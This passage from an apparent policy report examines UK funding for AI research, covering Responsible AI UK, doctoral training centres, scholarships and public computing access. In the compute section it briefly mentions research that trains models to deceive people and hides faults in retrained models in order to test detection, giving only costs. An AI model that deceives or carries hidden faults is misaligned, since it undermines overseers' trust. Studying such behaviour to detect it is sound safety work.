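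The remaining £81m or so went to nine university research hubs and ten smaller scoping projects. The hubs mainly develop AI or apply it to a field. APRIL, led by Themis Prodromakis at Edinburgh, applies it to electronics. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Queen Mary secures £1.23 million for AI research from UKRI*, Queen Mary won a part in both the hubs and the scoping projects. Its scoping project, CREAATIF, was funded through BRAID and assesses how AI affects creative work.

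For safety researchers, the £100m for AI research was linked to the white paper on controlling AI mostly by timing. Ministers could announce the two together, but a hub did not have to study regulation or risk to win a share of the money. In April 2024 Responsible AI UK invited the new hubs and doctoral training centres to a joint meeting in London, which more than 80 people attended. Hub leaders could learn useful skills there, such as how to check a system for bias or explain its decisions, but this was not funding for safety research.

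### A frontier competition for model builders

UKRI later applied the word "frontier" to building models. In April 2026, its Innovate UK arm opened a competition, *Frontier AI Discovery*, with at least £2.5m for feasibility studies. The competition defines frontier AI as any system that achieves the best benchmark results, or a new capability, "in a clearly specified area". Unlike the definition ministers used at Bletchley, this does not require a general-purpose model, so a small model that predicts alloy properties better than its rivals would qualify.

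Any UK-registered business, university, charity or public body could lead a project costing between £25,000 and £50,000 and lasting up to three months. The subjects were health, advanced materials, defence, and basic work on foundation models. Applicants had to describe their market and explain how they would protect their intellectual property. A safety group might have been able to apply under "generalisable explainable AI", but it would still have needed a commercial product in mind. Innovate UK warned that the chance of success could be as low as 2 per cent.

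The feasibility studies are meant to lead to a much larger second phase, with at least £50m for projects of £5m to £10m each, but Innovate UK has not yet approved the business case. Universities must account for 20 to 30 per cent of each project's costs, so they could receive a useful sum, though as partners in building models for industry. The word "frontier" in the title does not by itself make this safety funding.

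### Whether it was safety funding

The academics who received the responsible AI money had a good argument for calling it safety funding. Oswald said that a miscarriage of justice was "only a matter of time". If a faulty AI tool sends an innocent person to prison, AI has severely harmed that person, even if the tool is simple. Ramchurn said the keystones addressed existing or emerging problems. Researchers can measure those far more easily than the behaviour of models that nobody has built yet. The broad definition of AI safety in the Institute's founding paper also supported the academics' argument.

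Those who would count less of this money as AI safety funding can point to the projects it paid for. The Bletchley summit focused on weapons, cyber-attacks and loss of human control, while Responsible AI UK's 23 projects included work on bias in AI-generated music, online learning in Africa and the use of AI in elections. Judging by title, the project closest to the summit's concerns was a study of how to regulate AI in safety-critical systems. The programme sorted its projects under 12 subjects, such as culture, labour and sustainability. None was alignment or dangerous capabilities, and the closest was "verification", which meant checking systems mathematically.

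Responsible AI UK had made a similar distinction in its keystone call, writing that the government had recently highlighted "longer-term AI safety issues" but that "short to medium term risks remain outstanding". Its team also helped to found the AI Fringe, a series of events for academics, companies and civil society held around the time of the summit. The organisers wanted a wider discussion than the summit's, and the keystones were consistent with that aim.

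The £31m competition closed before ministers had announced any frontier safety programme, and its terms were public, so it would be unfair to accuse UKRI of diverting safety money. The keystone projects are more open to criticism, because the call came out after the Bletchley summit and its rules made it hard for a purely technical group to apply. The organisers could still reasonably have argued that the new AI Safety Institute would deal with frontier models and that they should cover everything else.

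The AI Safety Institute had no grants to give universities when the keystone competition opened. Its first grant programme opened only in May 2024, the month the keystone projects began. Until then, the UK could be said to be spending more than £130m on AI safety, if the Taskforce's £100m was added to the £31m for responsible AI, but neither programme had a themed competition that suited alignment research. The responsible AI money is therefore best counted separately. It paid for research on real harms, but including it would make AI safety in the narrow sense look much better funded than it was.

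### The programmes in 2026

Responsible AI UK has about 18 months left on its original grant. UKRI added £4m in 2024 for the keystones and satellites, bringing the total funding to £35m. All three keystones are under way, and the first group of skills projects has finished. RAi UK (2025) estimated that its researchers had won at least £3m in further funding, although the same report gives a figure of £1.9m from Researchfish, the system UK academics use to record the results of their grants.

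The programme has moved further towards helping organisations adopt AI. It planned trials in the health service for 2026 and made the use of AI in critical national infrastructure the theme of its annual meeting. In January 2026, RAi UK (2026) announced 11 more grants, worth just under £200,000 in total or about £18,000 each, for work on sustainability, skills, engineering, and the costs and benefits of using AI. In one project, Carsten Maple's team at Warwick is working with Singapore's AI Safety Institute on national AI governance. RAi UK said the new projects aligned closely with the AI Opportunities Action Plan, whereas its keystone projects two years earlier had been about the "pressing challenges" of rapid advances in AI.

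Much of Trustworthy Autonomous Systems continues in Responsible AI UK, through its staff, small projects and workshops for designing new research. BRAID was still a separate programme when it funded the scoping projects of 2024. Any successor to Responsible AI UK after March 2028 would come under UKRI's 2026 AI strategy.

### Funding record

- Announced: £138.5m, made up of £35m for Responsible AI UK, £100m in the February 2024 package and £3.5m for BRAID. This leaves out Frontier AI Discovery.
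- Traceable to universities: about £32m awarded, of which £31m went to the Southampton consortium, including the keystones, and £1.23m to Queen Mary. The total is nearer £26m if the £31m is a full-cost figure.
- Narrow AI safety: none of the £10.5m awarded to the keystones; unknown for the rest.

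## Doctoral training centres, fellowships and scholarships

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, ministers announced £118m for AI skills. The government's press release, *Britain to be made AI match-fit with £118 million skills package*, described £117m of this as "previously-announced" funding for 12 doctoral training centres, which ministers were naming for the first time. The other £1m was for a new scheme to help AI researchers move to the UK.

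A doctoral training centre gives a small safety group PhD students without the group having to win a grant for each one. This helps only if the group's university has a centre in a suitable field and the centre chooses students who want to work on safety.

### How a centre works

Universities bid for a centre alone or together, usually with companies and public bodies as partners. For the 2023 round, UKRI expected each centre to have 20 to 40 potential supervisors and to recruit at least 10 students a year for five years. The grant runs for eight and a half years, which covers six months of preparation and five annual intakes of four-year PhDs. The last students finish in 2032.

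UKRI offered to pay 100 per cent of the costs it allowed, instead of its usual 80 per cent, but it excluded buildings, overheads and the time academics spend on supervision. Its money had to cover at least half of each student's fees, research expenses and stipend (a tax-free living allowance), and partners or the university could pay the rest. The centre for AI in farming led by Lincoln, for example, planned to train 60 students, 40 with UKRI's money and 20 with money from industry and its own universities. Across all 12 centres, UKRI reported £110m in contributions from partners. Some of that is access to equipment or expertise, which cannot cover students' living costs.

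Bidders had to choose at least one of seven priority areas. Six were fields in which to apply AI, such as health, agriculture and defence. The seventh, responsible and trustworthy AI, was for systems that are secure, safe and reliable, and that people can investigate when they fail. An alignment group could have bid in this area, but only with an application in mind, because UKRI sent purely mathematical and computational work to a separate EPSRC competition. Each university could lead only two bids, so alignment researchers at a large university would first have had to compete with colleagues proposing centres on subjects such as cancer or the climate.

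The competition for doctoral training centres had closed to new bids by the time Sunak's government was planning a summit on frontier AI. Outline bids were due on 23 February 2023, the same day as bids for Responsible AI UK. Panels met on 25 and 26 April, starting the day after ministers announced the Taskforce. UKRI then invited 32 consortia to submit full proposals by July, which could not substantially change the centres they had outlined (UKRI, 2023).

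### The 2018 and 2023 rounds

The first round of AI centres began with £100m in 2018. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists 16 centres at 14 universities, which were to train about 1,000 students over eight years. Ministers also announced this round more than once. The University of Bath (2019) said in February that it would host one of the 16 centres. That October, Times Higher Education's *UK names 14 AI doctoral training centres in £370 million PhD plan* (2019) reported the 14 host universities as news and said the first 200 students had arrived.

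| | 2018 round | 2023 round |
|---|---|---|
| Centres | 16 | 12 |
| Government money | £100m | £117m |
| Money and help from partners and universities | £101m | £110m |
| Planned students | About 1,000 | 600, at the expected minimum of 50 per centre |
| Government money per centre | £6.25m | £9.75m |
| Students per centre | About 62 | 50 |
| Government money per student | £100,000 | £195,000 |
| First students start | 2019 | 2024 |
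| First students finish | 2023 | 2028 |
| Last students finish | 2027 | 2032 |

The table exaggerates the rise in the government's cost per student, which appears to have almost doubled, because several centres plan to recruit more than the minimum number of students. If all 12 recruited 60 each, as York and Lincoln intend to, the cost would be £162,500 for each of 720 students. Prices also rose between the two rounds, and UKRI added an allowance for future inflation to the 2023 awards. The average award per centre looks about right, since Northumbria University's *Record funding boost enhances Northumbria's global reputation for AI research and teaching* (2023) put the university's award at up to £9m.

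A student on UKRI's current minimum stipend of £21,000 a year receives £84,000 over four years. The rest of the funding for each student pays for fees, research expenses, taught courses and the staff who run the centre. At the same cost per student, a centre for 50 alignment students, which ministers did not include in the Bletchley package, would cost the government a little under £10m, slightly more than the AI Safety Institute's £8.5m grant programme.

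### The centres for safety and trust

Five centres across the two rounds had safety, trust or something close to it in their stated purpose.

| Centre | Universities | First intake | Planned students | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and Trusted AI | King's College London, Imperial | 2019 | Five intakes, the fifth of 20 | Verifying and explaining AI systems |
| Accountable, Responsible and Transparent AI | Bath | 2019 | At least 60 | Informed and ethical decisions about using AI |
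| Lifelong Safety Assurance of AI-enabled Autonomous Systems (SAINTS) | York | 2024 | 60 | Keeping AI systems safe after they enter use |
| Responsible and Trustworthy in-the-world NLP | Edinburgh | 2024 | Over 50 | Social, legal and technical problems of language systems |
| Dependable and Deployable AI for Robotics (D2AIR) | Heriot-Watt, Edinburgh | 2024 | At least 50 expected | Robots that are safe to use in homes and industry |

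In December 2023, the University of York's *Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI* called SAINTS the UK's "first and only multidisciplinary PhD programme focused solely on" AI safety. Its students learn safety assurance, which means building up evidence that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and railways, but an AI system may keep learning after it enters service, and people change how they use it. The York team gave the example of a cancer screening system that must adapt to regional differences in care and to new medical knowledge without endangering patients. One of the programme's partners is NATS, which runs air traffic control and said in the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS* that its systems need approval and continual assessment.

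According to the University of York, the centre's leaders said at its announcement that methods for dealing with safety already existed and that "we don't need to reinvent the wheel". That claim is easier to defend for air traffic control than for a frontier model, because an assessor can list what a control system must never do, but nobody can write a similar list for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for different tasks. SAINTS is therefore about the safety of AI, but most of its work falls outside the narrow definition. A student there could still choose a project on frontier models if a supervisor agreed.

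Students at the Edinburgh centre study the technology behind frontier models, since natural language processing (NLP) includes systems such as ChatGPT. The centre's bid focused on bias, the ethics of language data and the loss of human agency, so it falls under responsible AI. D2AIR combined the responsible AI priority with a business productivity theme. Its two directors had held leading roles in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems, the forerunner of Responsible AI UK.

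The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's and Imperial, comes closer to narrow AI safety. It specialises in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit rules and models that a person or a program can check. Its *PhD programme* explains that such models can be verified, and that solutions based on them can be guaranteed safe and correct. ARIA later began its Safeguarded AI programme with a similar hope. The centre's students have worked on verifying neural networks and on "shielding", which is meant to keep a learning system from taking unsafe actions. Others have studied privacy in chatbots and farm workers' views of fruit-picking robots.

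UKRI did not renew this centre. Its director, Elizabeth Black, led a bid for a successor called Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI), which would have combined symbolic methods with machine learning. The bid reached the shortlist of 32 but was not among the 12 that UKRI funded. UKRI had warned that existing centres would get no preference, and it gave reviewers no information about those centres. The leaders of first-round centres at Swansea, Leeds and Queen Mary were also shortlisted but lost, while leaders at Bristol, Imperial and Edinburgh won again.

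Six of the 32 shortlisted bids had safety, trust, responsibility or dependability in their titles. Three of those six won, a higher success rate than for the shortlist as a whole, so the results give no sign that the panels disliked the subject. Black and Simone Stumpf, who was named on another losing bid, later worked together on PHAWM, a keystone project of Responsible AI UK.

King's College London now runs its own doctoral programme under the STaR-AI name. The original centre is still training its last students, including the 20 who joined in October 2023 (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, 2023) and should finish in 2027. The centre has also advertised at least four studentships at King's for "aligned" students, who take part in its activities but are funded from elsewhere (UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, *Apply Now*).

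Counting only these specialist centres probably misses some safety students, because EPSRC also funds centres in general machine learning where a student could spend four years on alignment. These include one at Oxford on autonomous machines and another at Imperial and Oxford on statistics and machine learning.

### Why doctoral funding changes late

In the 2023 round, the first students arrived 19 months after the deadline for outline bids. Their PhDs take four years, so the first of them will finish about five and a half years after that deadline.

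If ministers had launched a doctoral training centre for alignment at the Bletchley summit, with bids due the same day, its first students would have started in autumn 2025 on UKRI's timetable and would finish in 2029. By the time they started, the AI Safety Institute had already been renamed the AI Security Institute, in February 2025. A centre for AI security with bids due on the day of the renaming would have taken its first students in autumn 2026, after Starmer had left office, and they would finish their PhDs in 2030.

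The delay also protects researchers from changes in policy. The University of York will keep recruiting until 2028 even if ministers rename the subject. It has closed applications for 2026/27 and plans another competition for the following year. A group funded by a one-year government scheme would have much less reason to take on a student for four years.

Research can change faster than the centres. Students publish before they finish, and a student who starts in 2026 can choose a topic that did not exist when UKRI picked the centre. The supervisors are harder to change because the winning consortium assembled them years earlier, so a centre full of robotics experts will probably keep producing robotics theses.

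### Fellowships and relocation grants

Fellowships and relocation grants work faster because they support people who are already trained. UKRI's Turing AI Fellowships date from the same period as the first AI centres. The Russell Group's *PhDs to embrace challenges with AI* (October 2019) reported that the first five fellows would work at Cambridge, Exeter, Manchester, Oxford and Warwick.

In June 2025, Kyle added a new kind of fellowship, the Turing Pioneer Fellowships, with £25.2m in funding. According to the press release *Top talent backed with master's funding*, they are for established professionals from any part of science, the humanities or industry who want to apply AI to a problem in their own field. Fellows receive research money and an AI mentor, and the first were due to start by autumn 2026. The scheme is a poor fit for alignment researchers, who already have AI skills and whose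 field is AI itself.

The £1m in the Bletchley package paid for AI Futures Grants, which the Department for Business and Trade designed for launch in 2024. They cover the cost of moving to the UK, including visas and the health surcharge for a researcher's family, transport of belongings, and the sale of a home. *AI Futures Grants Partners* lists 16 organisations that received them. Six are universities (Coventry, Imperial, Oxford, Queen Mary, Queen's Belfast and Sheffield), and the other ten are companies or other bodies.

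Apollo Research is the only one of the Taskforce's 11 partners listed as an AI safety organisation. Most of the other companies use AI for purposes such as clinical trials, building design or finding new materials. An equal split of the money would have given each partner £62,500. That could help an organisation bring over several people, but it does not pay their salaries, so a university group could benefit only if it already had a funded post to offer.

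### Scholarships and higher stipends

In the same June 2025 announcement, Kyle created the Spärck AI scholarships, named after the British computer scientist Karen Spärck Jones. They pay the fees and living costs of at least 100 master's students from the UK and abroad. The government shares the cost with nine universities: Bristol, Cambridge, Edinburgh, Imperial, Manchester, Newcastle, Oxford, Southampton and University College London (UCL). It is contributing £17.2m, or £172,000 for each of 100 students. That is far more than a one-year degree costs, so the money probably covers several yearly intakes. According to the *TechFirst* guidance, applications opened on 28 January 2026 for courses beginning that October.

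For safety groups, the most promising part of the offer is a possible placement at the AI Security Institute. A student could see how the Institute tests models before deciding whether to do a PhD. However, scholars have to apply for placements, and the other options listed are all technology companies, including Darktrace and Faculty. In a notice to suppliers, DSIT said that whoever ran its TechGrad scholarships would have to handle data on people who had undergone national security vetting, but that this requirement did not apply to the Spärck scheme. A scholar who wanted to work on the Institute's more sensitive tests would presumably need separate clearance.

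The government has also raised some PhD students' stipends through TechExpert, a pilot scheme that adds up to £10,000 a year for 500 new students who qualify for UK fees. At York, this brings the stipend to £31,000. If all 500 received the full amount for four years, the scheme would cost £20m. The published list has 39 centres and similar programmes, so each would get about 13 of the students on average, roughly one year's intake.

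Nine of the 12 AI centres from 2023 are on the list, including SAINTS and Edinburgh's language centre, but D2AIR is not. Students from abroad cannot receive the extra money even at listed centres. The University of Edinburgh's *TechExpert* (2025) told applicants to its defence and security centre that UKRI, EPSRC and DSIT had set this rule, and that it could not afford to make up the difference. A student from abroad can therefore receive £40,000 less over four years than a home student at the same centre. This may make it harder for safety groups recruiting worldwide to attract their first-choice candidates.

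### What ministers wanted in 2023 and 2025

Donelan said in October 2023 that she wanted AI to improve people's quality of life and "productivity at work", and to work "safely, ethically and responsibly". According to the press release, AI safety was one of the crucial areas that needed research talent, and every student in the new centres would receive training in safe AI. UKRI had asked bidders to describe their approach to training in responsible AI on no more than one side of A4.

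Kyle's statement in June 2025 was about "highly skilled jobs" and economic growth, and did not mention safety. The press release mentioned the AI Security Institute once, as a place for students to gain work experience, and had no equivalent of the earlier promise about safety training.

There is a contrast, but growth was already prominent in 2023. Donelan's package was meant to make Britain "match-fit" for AI, and its announcement also covered chest scans and teachers' workloads. Only one of the seven priority areas for the 2023 centres was about making AI responsible or safe.

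The eligible subjects changed less than the language used to describe them. Officials chose centres for TechExpert because they matched the government's Industrial Strategy, mainly the six "frontier industries" in its digital and technology section, and the centres then described their existing work in those terms. York could get the money without giving up safety research, as long as it called safety a national capability. Its advertisement, reproduced by WeAreDevelopers as *UKRI funded PhD in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, invited students to help "grow the UK's national capability in AI safety". Oxford's environmental centre, Intelligent Earth, used the same phrase but ended it with "AI for the Environment", and the Edinburgh centre used it for defence and security.

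Eligibility by nationality changed more. The 2023 package aimed largely to attract people from abroad. Besides the relocation grants, it included a visa scheme for young AI researchers and 15 scholarships for international students, some of them in AI. In 2025 the government kept the Spärck scholarships open to foreign students but reserved the higher PhD stipends for those paying UK fees. GovDiff's *TechExpert* (2026), a record of edits to the government's web page, indicates that by July 2026 the stipend scheme had become "TechFirst PhD Support" and its description opened with growth and innovation.

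Apart from the doctoral places in UKRI's two new research laboratories, the schemes of 2025 and 2026 do little to increase the number of PhD students working on AI safety. TechExpert pays more to students the centres would have recruited anyway. That may improve the quality of applicants and stop some from leaving for industry, but it doesn't add places at the centres.

### Where the graduates go

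UKRI gave no figures on what earlier graduates went on to do when it announced the 2023 centres. It would have had few, since the first students from the 2018 round were only just finishing. On the normal timetable, the first students from the 2023 round will finish in 2028 at the earliest.

The best evidence of safety research comes from individual careers at King's and Imperial. According to the UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI, Richard Willis was due to start a postdoctoral post in June 2025 on a project about cooperative behaviour in AI systems, funded by the AI Security Institute. Public money announced in 2018 had paid for his doctoral training, and nobody was planning the later government grant when he applied for his PhD. Israel Mason-Williams, a student aligned with the centre, won a fellowship meant to start careers in European AI policy.

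The centre chose to publicise these cases, so they cannot show how many graduates left safety research. The centres also encourage students to consider industry. King's and Imperial designed their training with companies and offered internships at partner organisations, and Edinburgh named DeepMind, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the partners in the bid for its language centre. A graduate who joins one of these companies is a success for a government that wants growth, but a loss for a university safety group that hoped to keep them. The graduate may still work on safety at the company.

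### Funding record

- Announced: £160.4m, made up of £117m for the 2023 centres, £1m for AI Futures Grants, £17.2m for Spärck scholarships and £25.2m for Turing Pioneer Fellowships. This leaves out TechExpert, the 2018 round and £8.1m for other postgraduate scholarships in AI and data science.
- Traceable to universities: £117m awarded to the 12 centres as a group, of which up to £9m went to Northumbria; unknown for the other centres individually and for the other schemes.
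- Narrow AI safety: unknown; it is not the main subject of any of the 12 centres.

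## Public computing power for academic researchers

A PhD student can cheaply send questions to a company's chatbot, but sees only the answers. Interpretability research, which tries to explain what happens inside a model as it works, requires the model's parameters, the billions of numbers it learned in training. So do experiments in which researchers train a model to deceive people and then test ways to detect the deception. University groups do this work on open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters, but they must find their own graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs.

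Memory sets the minimum number of chips. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each, and an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so two chips can just about store the model. Retraining all of it takes roughly eight times as much memory, because the computer must also keep track of how to adjust every parameter. That fills 14 chips, but in practice a group would rent 16 because suppliers usually offer them in eights. The largest open-weight models are several times bigger.

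### The price of one experiment

Suppose a group retrains this model 20 times, hiding a different fault in it each time, and each run takes 16 chips for two days. The retraining uses 15,360 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one chip running for one hour). Searching the models for the faults, on eight chips for 30 days, adds 5,760. At an assumed commercial price of £2.50 per GPU hour, the experiment costs £52,800.

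A three-year grant of £400,000, again an invented figure, might include £300,000 for one researcher and £60,000 for the academic's own time, leaving £40,000 for everything else. That would not be enough to run the experiment even once. One of the £18,000 grants that Responsible AI UK announced in January 2026 would cover about a third of the experiment's cost.

Many research groups save money by retraining only a small part of the model, or by using a model a tenth of the size. But a method that detects deception in a small model may fail in the large models that are the reason for the research.

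### Promised, shelved and promised again

In the March 2023 Budget, a month before ministers announced the Taskforce, the government promised £900m for an "exascale" supercomputer and an AI Research Resource (AIRR), as Coveney and Highfield (2024) recalled in *The UK can’t continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*. An exascale machine can do a quintillion (a 1 followed by 18 zeros) calculations per second.

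That autumn the Frontier AI Taskforce helped DSIT and the University of Bristol set up Isambard-AI, the larger of AIRR's first two machines. On 1 November, the first day of the Bletchley summit, UKRI announced £300m for AIRR's first phase, including Dawn, a new supercomputer at Cambridge. Sunak's ministers also promised another £500m for AIRR and £800m for the exascale machine, which would go to Edinburgh. If none of these sums overlapped, the original £900m had grown to £1.6bn by the 2024 election.

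In August 2024 Kyle shelved £800m for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh and a further £500m. The BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reports that DSIT said the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. The Conservatives replied that officials had expected DSIT to underspend that year. Both claims could be true, because one year's underspend would not cover an £800m supercomputer. Relying on the promise, the university had already spent £31m on a building for the machine. That November, Kyle told MPs that the project "did not exist in the first place", Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reports.

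By the time the government cut AI funding in August 2024, DSIT had already distributed the £300m for the first phase, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. Work on Isambard-AI therefore continued, but university groups lost the prospect of more capacity later.

The government revived both projects within a year. The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 set a goal of increasing public computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. In July, DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised up to £2bn for public computing, including over £1bn for AIRR and the £750m for Edinburgh from the Spending Review. Edinburgh's funding was slightly less than the Conservatives had promised, while AIRR's was at least twice the £500m that Kyle had shelved.

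DSIT expected yearly investment in AIRR to reach £300m only in 2029, and the next general election must take place by August of that year. The Edinburgh supercomputer should open in 2027, but it replaces an older national machine, ARCHER2, and will run both AI work and traditional simulations from fields unrelated to AI safety.

### From 2 exaflops to 21

According to the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), AIRR's capacity rose from 2 exaflops in 2024 to 21 in 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. An exaflop is a quintillion calculations per second. DSIT calculated that a billion people, each doing one sum a second, would need 665 years to match one second of AIRR's work.

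The "AI exaflop" is a unit of computing speed that, by convention, counts the low-precision calculations that are good enough for AI. The usual supercomputer rankings count more precise calculations, and on that measure Isambard-AI is well below one exaflop. Both figures describe a machine's top speed, and researchers still have to compete for time on it.

Starmer's government took credit for the tenfold rise, but Sunak's government had funded the machines that produced it. In a written answer in April 2026, Narayan told MPs that Isambard-AI was still under construction in July 2024, when early users had access to about 400 chips on Dawn. By July 2025, Isambard-AI had about 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had about 1,024 Intel chips, and neither figure had changed by April 2026.

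The first expansion under Labour was at Cambridge. In January 2026, DSIT promised £36m to increase capacity there sixfold by spring, using AMD chips (*Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful*, 2026). The expansion seems to have come late, since Cambridge's existing supercomputer, Dawn, was unchanged at the end of April, and the UK government (2025) did not add AMD to its online list of AIRR partners until 25 August 2026. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now offers time on a Cambridge machine called Zenith and no longer mentions Dawn.

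DSIT has also set aside up to £250m for AIRR to rent cloud computing from companies, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). UKRI says its own AI strategy will help to deliver both the £250m and the £36m, so adding the strategy's funding to the government's £2bn would count them twice.

Outside AIRR, UKRI is paying £76m for four more national computing systems and five years of support. Innovate UK's *New national computing resources to open doors for researchers* names the hosts as Birmingham, Cambridge, Edinburgh and University College London. Only Birmingham and Cambridge will have GPU-based systems, the kind suited to work on large models.

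### How researchers get time

AIRR is free to academics, who apply for GPU hours through a website. The award does not pay for staff, so the group must already employ someone who can use a supercomputer. The table shows the main routes, drawn from the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, an OECD summary, and the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). The last column uses the same assumed price of £2.50 an hour.

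| Route | Meant for | GPU hours per project | Time to use them | Commercial value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users from universities or industry | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to £25,000 |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to £50,000 |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | £125,000 to £375,000 |
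| AI open access call (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | £125,000 to £3.5m |

Gateway is the easiest route for a safety group. It has no closing date and is for testing and benchmarking algorithms, which make up much of safety research. The UK government also lets universities, but not companies, use it for fundamental research. But its 10,000 hours are less than half of what the experiment above would need, and a small company can get twice as much through Rapid Access. Gateway may be enough for work on smaller models.

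Larger awards go to groups that have already used GPUs. UKRI expected Innovator applicants to have completed a Gateway project, and treated the first month as a trial if they had not. In June 2025, the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) gave university and public-sector researchers one week to apply for time on Isambard-AI. Applicants had to show that they were held back by a lack of computing power rather than expertise. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting an expensive machine, but it disadvantages new groups that have never been able to afford GPUs.

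The limits on subject are a bigger obstacle. The June 2025 call covered fundamental AI research (especially robotics and other "embodied" AI), biosciences, materials, and defence and national security. An alignment group might have applied under fundamental AI research, and a group testing whether models can help with weapons might have applied under defence and national security. That November, the UK government's *AIRR Compute Opportunity* (2025) offered computing time for the priority areas of its AI for Science strategy, which are engineering biology, fusion energy, materials, medicine, quantum technology and "AI for scientific discovery". The 2026 open access call kept those areas.

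AI safety is not among the priority areas listed for 2026. The last area on the list includes new algorithms and software tools, so an interpretability group could try to describe its work in those terms. It would still be at a disadvantage, because fit with the priority areas was one of the four criteria, along with ambition, need for more computing power, and responsible research conduct.

### The 2026 allocation rules

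The open access call offered up to 8 million GPU hours on Isambard-AI, enough for five projects of the maximum size or 160 of the minimum. The machine's chips would supply about 48 million hours if they all ran all year, so the call offered about a sixth of one year's capacity.

UKRI asked applicants to review up to five of each other's proposals, and disqualified anyone who missed the review deadline. It planned to sort the applications into three tiers and give computing time to the top tier first, then to the middle tier until the hours ran out, using a partial lottery where necessary. A lottery can help proposals on unusual subjects, since reviewers' tastes don't decide between proposals of similar quality. However, a safety proposal would first have had to score well with reviewers who, judging by the call's subjects, were mostly applying AI to other sciences.

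Only a lecturer or someone of similar rank could lead a university project, so PhD students and fixed-term researchers in a safety group would have needed a senior colleague to apply on their behalf.

Government officials also have more say here than in a normal research council competition. A joint team from UKRI and DBIST, the department that took over research from DSIT, makes the final decision. UKRI and DBIST can pause a project to make room for high-priority work or an urgent national need, though they promise to give as much notice as possible.

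These rules follow from principles that DSIT set out in 2025, including "big bets over small wins" and "inclusivity, but not equality". There is a case for both, since training a large model takes hundreds of chips at once, which would be impossible if a machine were divided evenly among all applicants. Some of the most useful safety experiments require training at this scale, but the government has prioritised other subjects, which puts safety researchers at a disadvantage.

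### The Institute's share

DSIT guaranteed dedicated access for two bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies. It did not state what percentage either would receive. Each body decides how to divide its hours.

The Institute's hours are the only capacity the roadmap reserves for safety, and none are set aside for universities, though the Institute could share them with academic partners. It separately offers computing credits to recipients of its Alignment Project grants.

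The Institute needs its computing time for testing new models at short notice. A university group that wants to check the Institute's results, or investigate something the Institute has not thought of, needs its own chips.

### Who has gained so far

Universities have been AIRR's heaviest users. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that 43 universities had run 414 projects by the time the consultancy London Economics carried out an evaluation for the government. Most surveyed users thought the benefits were worth the effort of getting access, and about two-fifths of all users reported new innovations, products or services.

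It is unknown how many of the 414 projects studied AI safety, and there appears to be no public list of safety projects that received computing time. The examples DSIT picked from more than 350 projects on Dawn were personalised cancer vaccines and research on the changing environment. Some safety projects have probably received time, since Gateway is open to them, but nobody outside UKRI and the host universities can say how much.

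The 2026 rules most clearly benefit start-ups backed by the Sovereign AI Unit and scientists who apply AI in the priority fields. Doubleword, a company founded by researchers from University College London and Oxford, has benefited from Isambard-AI and claims to have tripled efficiency in earlier work there. It has since won a £2m contract to help the government run AI models on computers in the UK, according to LBC's *British AI firms handed first contracts in £180m government scheme*.

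Competition for computing time is likely to get worse. AIRR had enough capacity for its users during the period London Economics studied, but the consultancy warned that demand was already starting to approach the limit, particularly because of the Sovereign AI Unit's companies. Salmon also describes a forecast by the consultancy Technopolis that British demand for AI computing will rise from 33–40 billion GPU hours a year to 1.1 trillion by 2031. Those totals are hard to reconcile with a national machine that supplies 48 million, but demand is predicted to grow about thirtyfold, while AIRR is due to grow twentyfold. If both forecasts are right, computing time will be scarcer in 2030 than it is now, and subjects that are not on the priority list will be among the first to go without it.

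### Funding record

- Announced: up to £2.3bn, made up of £300m for AIRR's first phase and up to £2bn for public computing to 2030. This leaves out the £1.3bn shelved in 2024.
- Traceable to universities: £112m for machines, of which £36m is for Cambridge's AIRR upgrade and £76m for four universities as a group. The value of the computing time that research groups received is unknown.
- Narrow AI safety: unknown.

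## The AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025

In July 2024, the month Labour took office, Kyle asked Matt Clifford to write a plan for AI. Clifford was a technology entrepreneur and the chair of ARIA, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). On 13 January 2025, DSIT published his 50 recommendations and the government's response, in which Starmer endorsed them.

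Clifford's main aim in the plan, which the UK government published as an independent report, was economic growth. He recommended investing in computing power, data and skills; spreading AI through public services and businesses; and building British companies at the frontier. He cited an estimate, from a report on Google's impact in the UK, that wider use of AI could add £400bn to the economy by 2030.

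Clifford called this investment a "crucial asymmetric bet". He argued that the UK would still gain from better computers and better-trained people if progress in AI slowed, but that if it continued, a country without a stake in advanced AI would have no say in decisions about science, technology and work. He concluded that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much. Similar reasoning would support spending on safety research, since a severe accident would be far worse than unnecessary research, but Clifford did not make that argument.

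Matt Clifford's AI Opportunities Action Plan gave the usual funders of university research a small role. It named UKRI once, in a recommendation about giving researchers credit for creating data sets, and UKRI's Innovate UK arm once, as a source of money for start-ups. It mentioned ARIA, which Clifford chaired, only as a model for allocating computing time. Any new money for academic safety research would have to come mainly through the AI Safety Institute.

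### What Clifford wrote about safety

In the plan, Clifford listed "global leadership on AI safety and governance via the AI Safety Institute" among the UK's strengths. He called these strengths "crucial prerequisites", without which his ambitions would not be credible.

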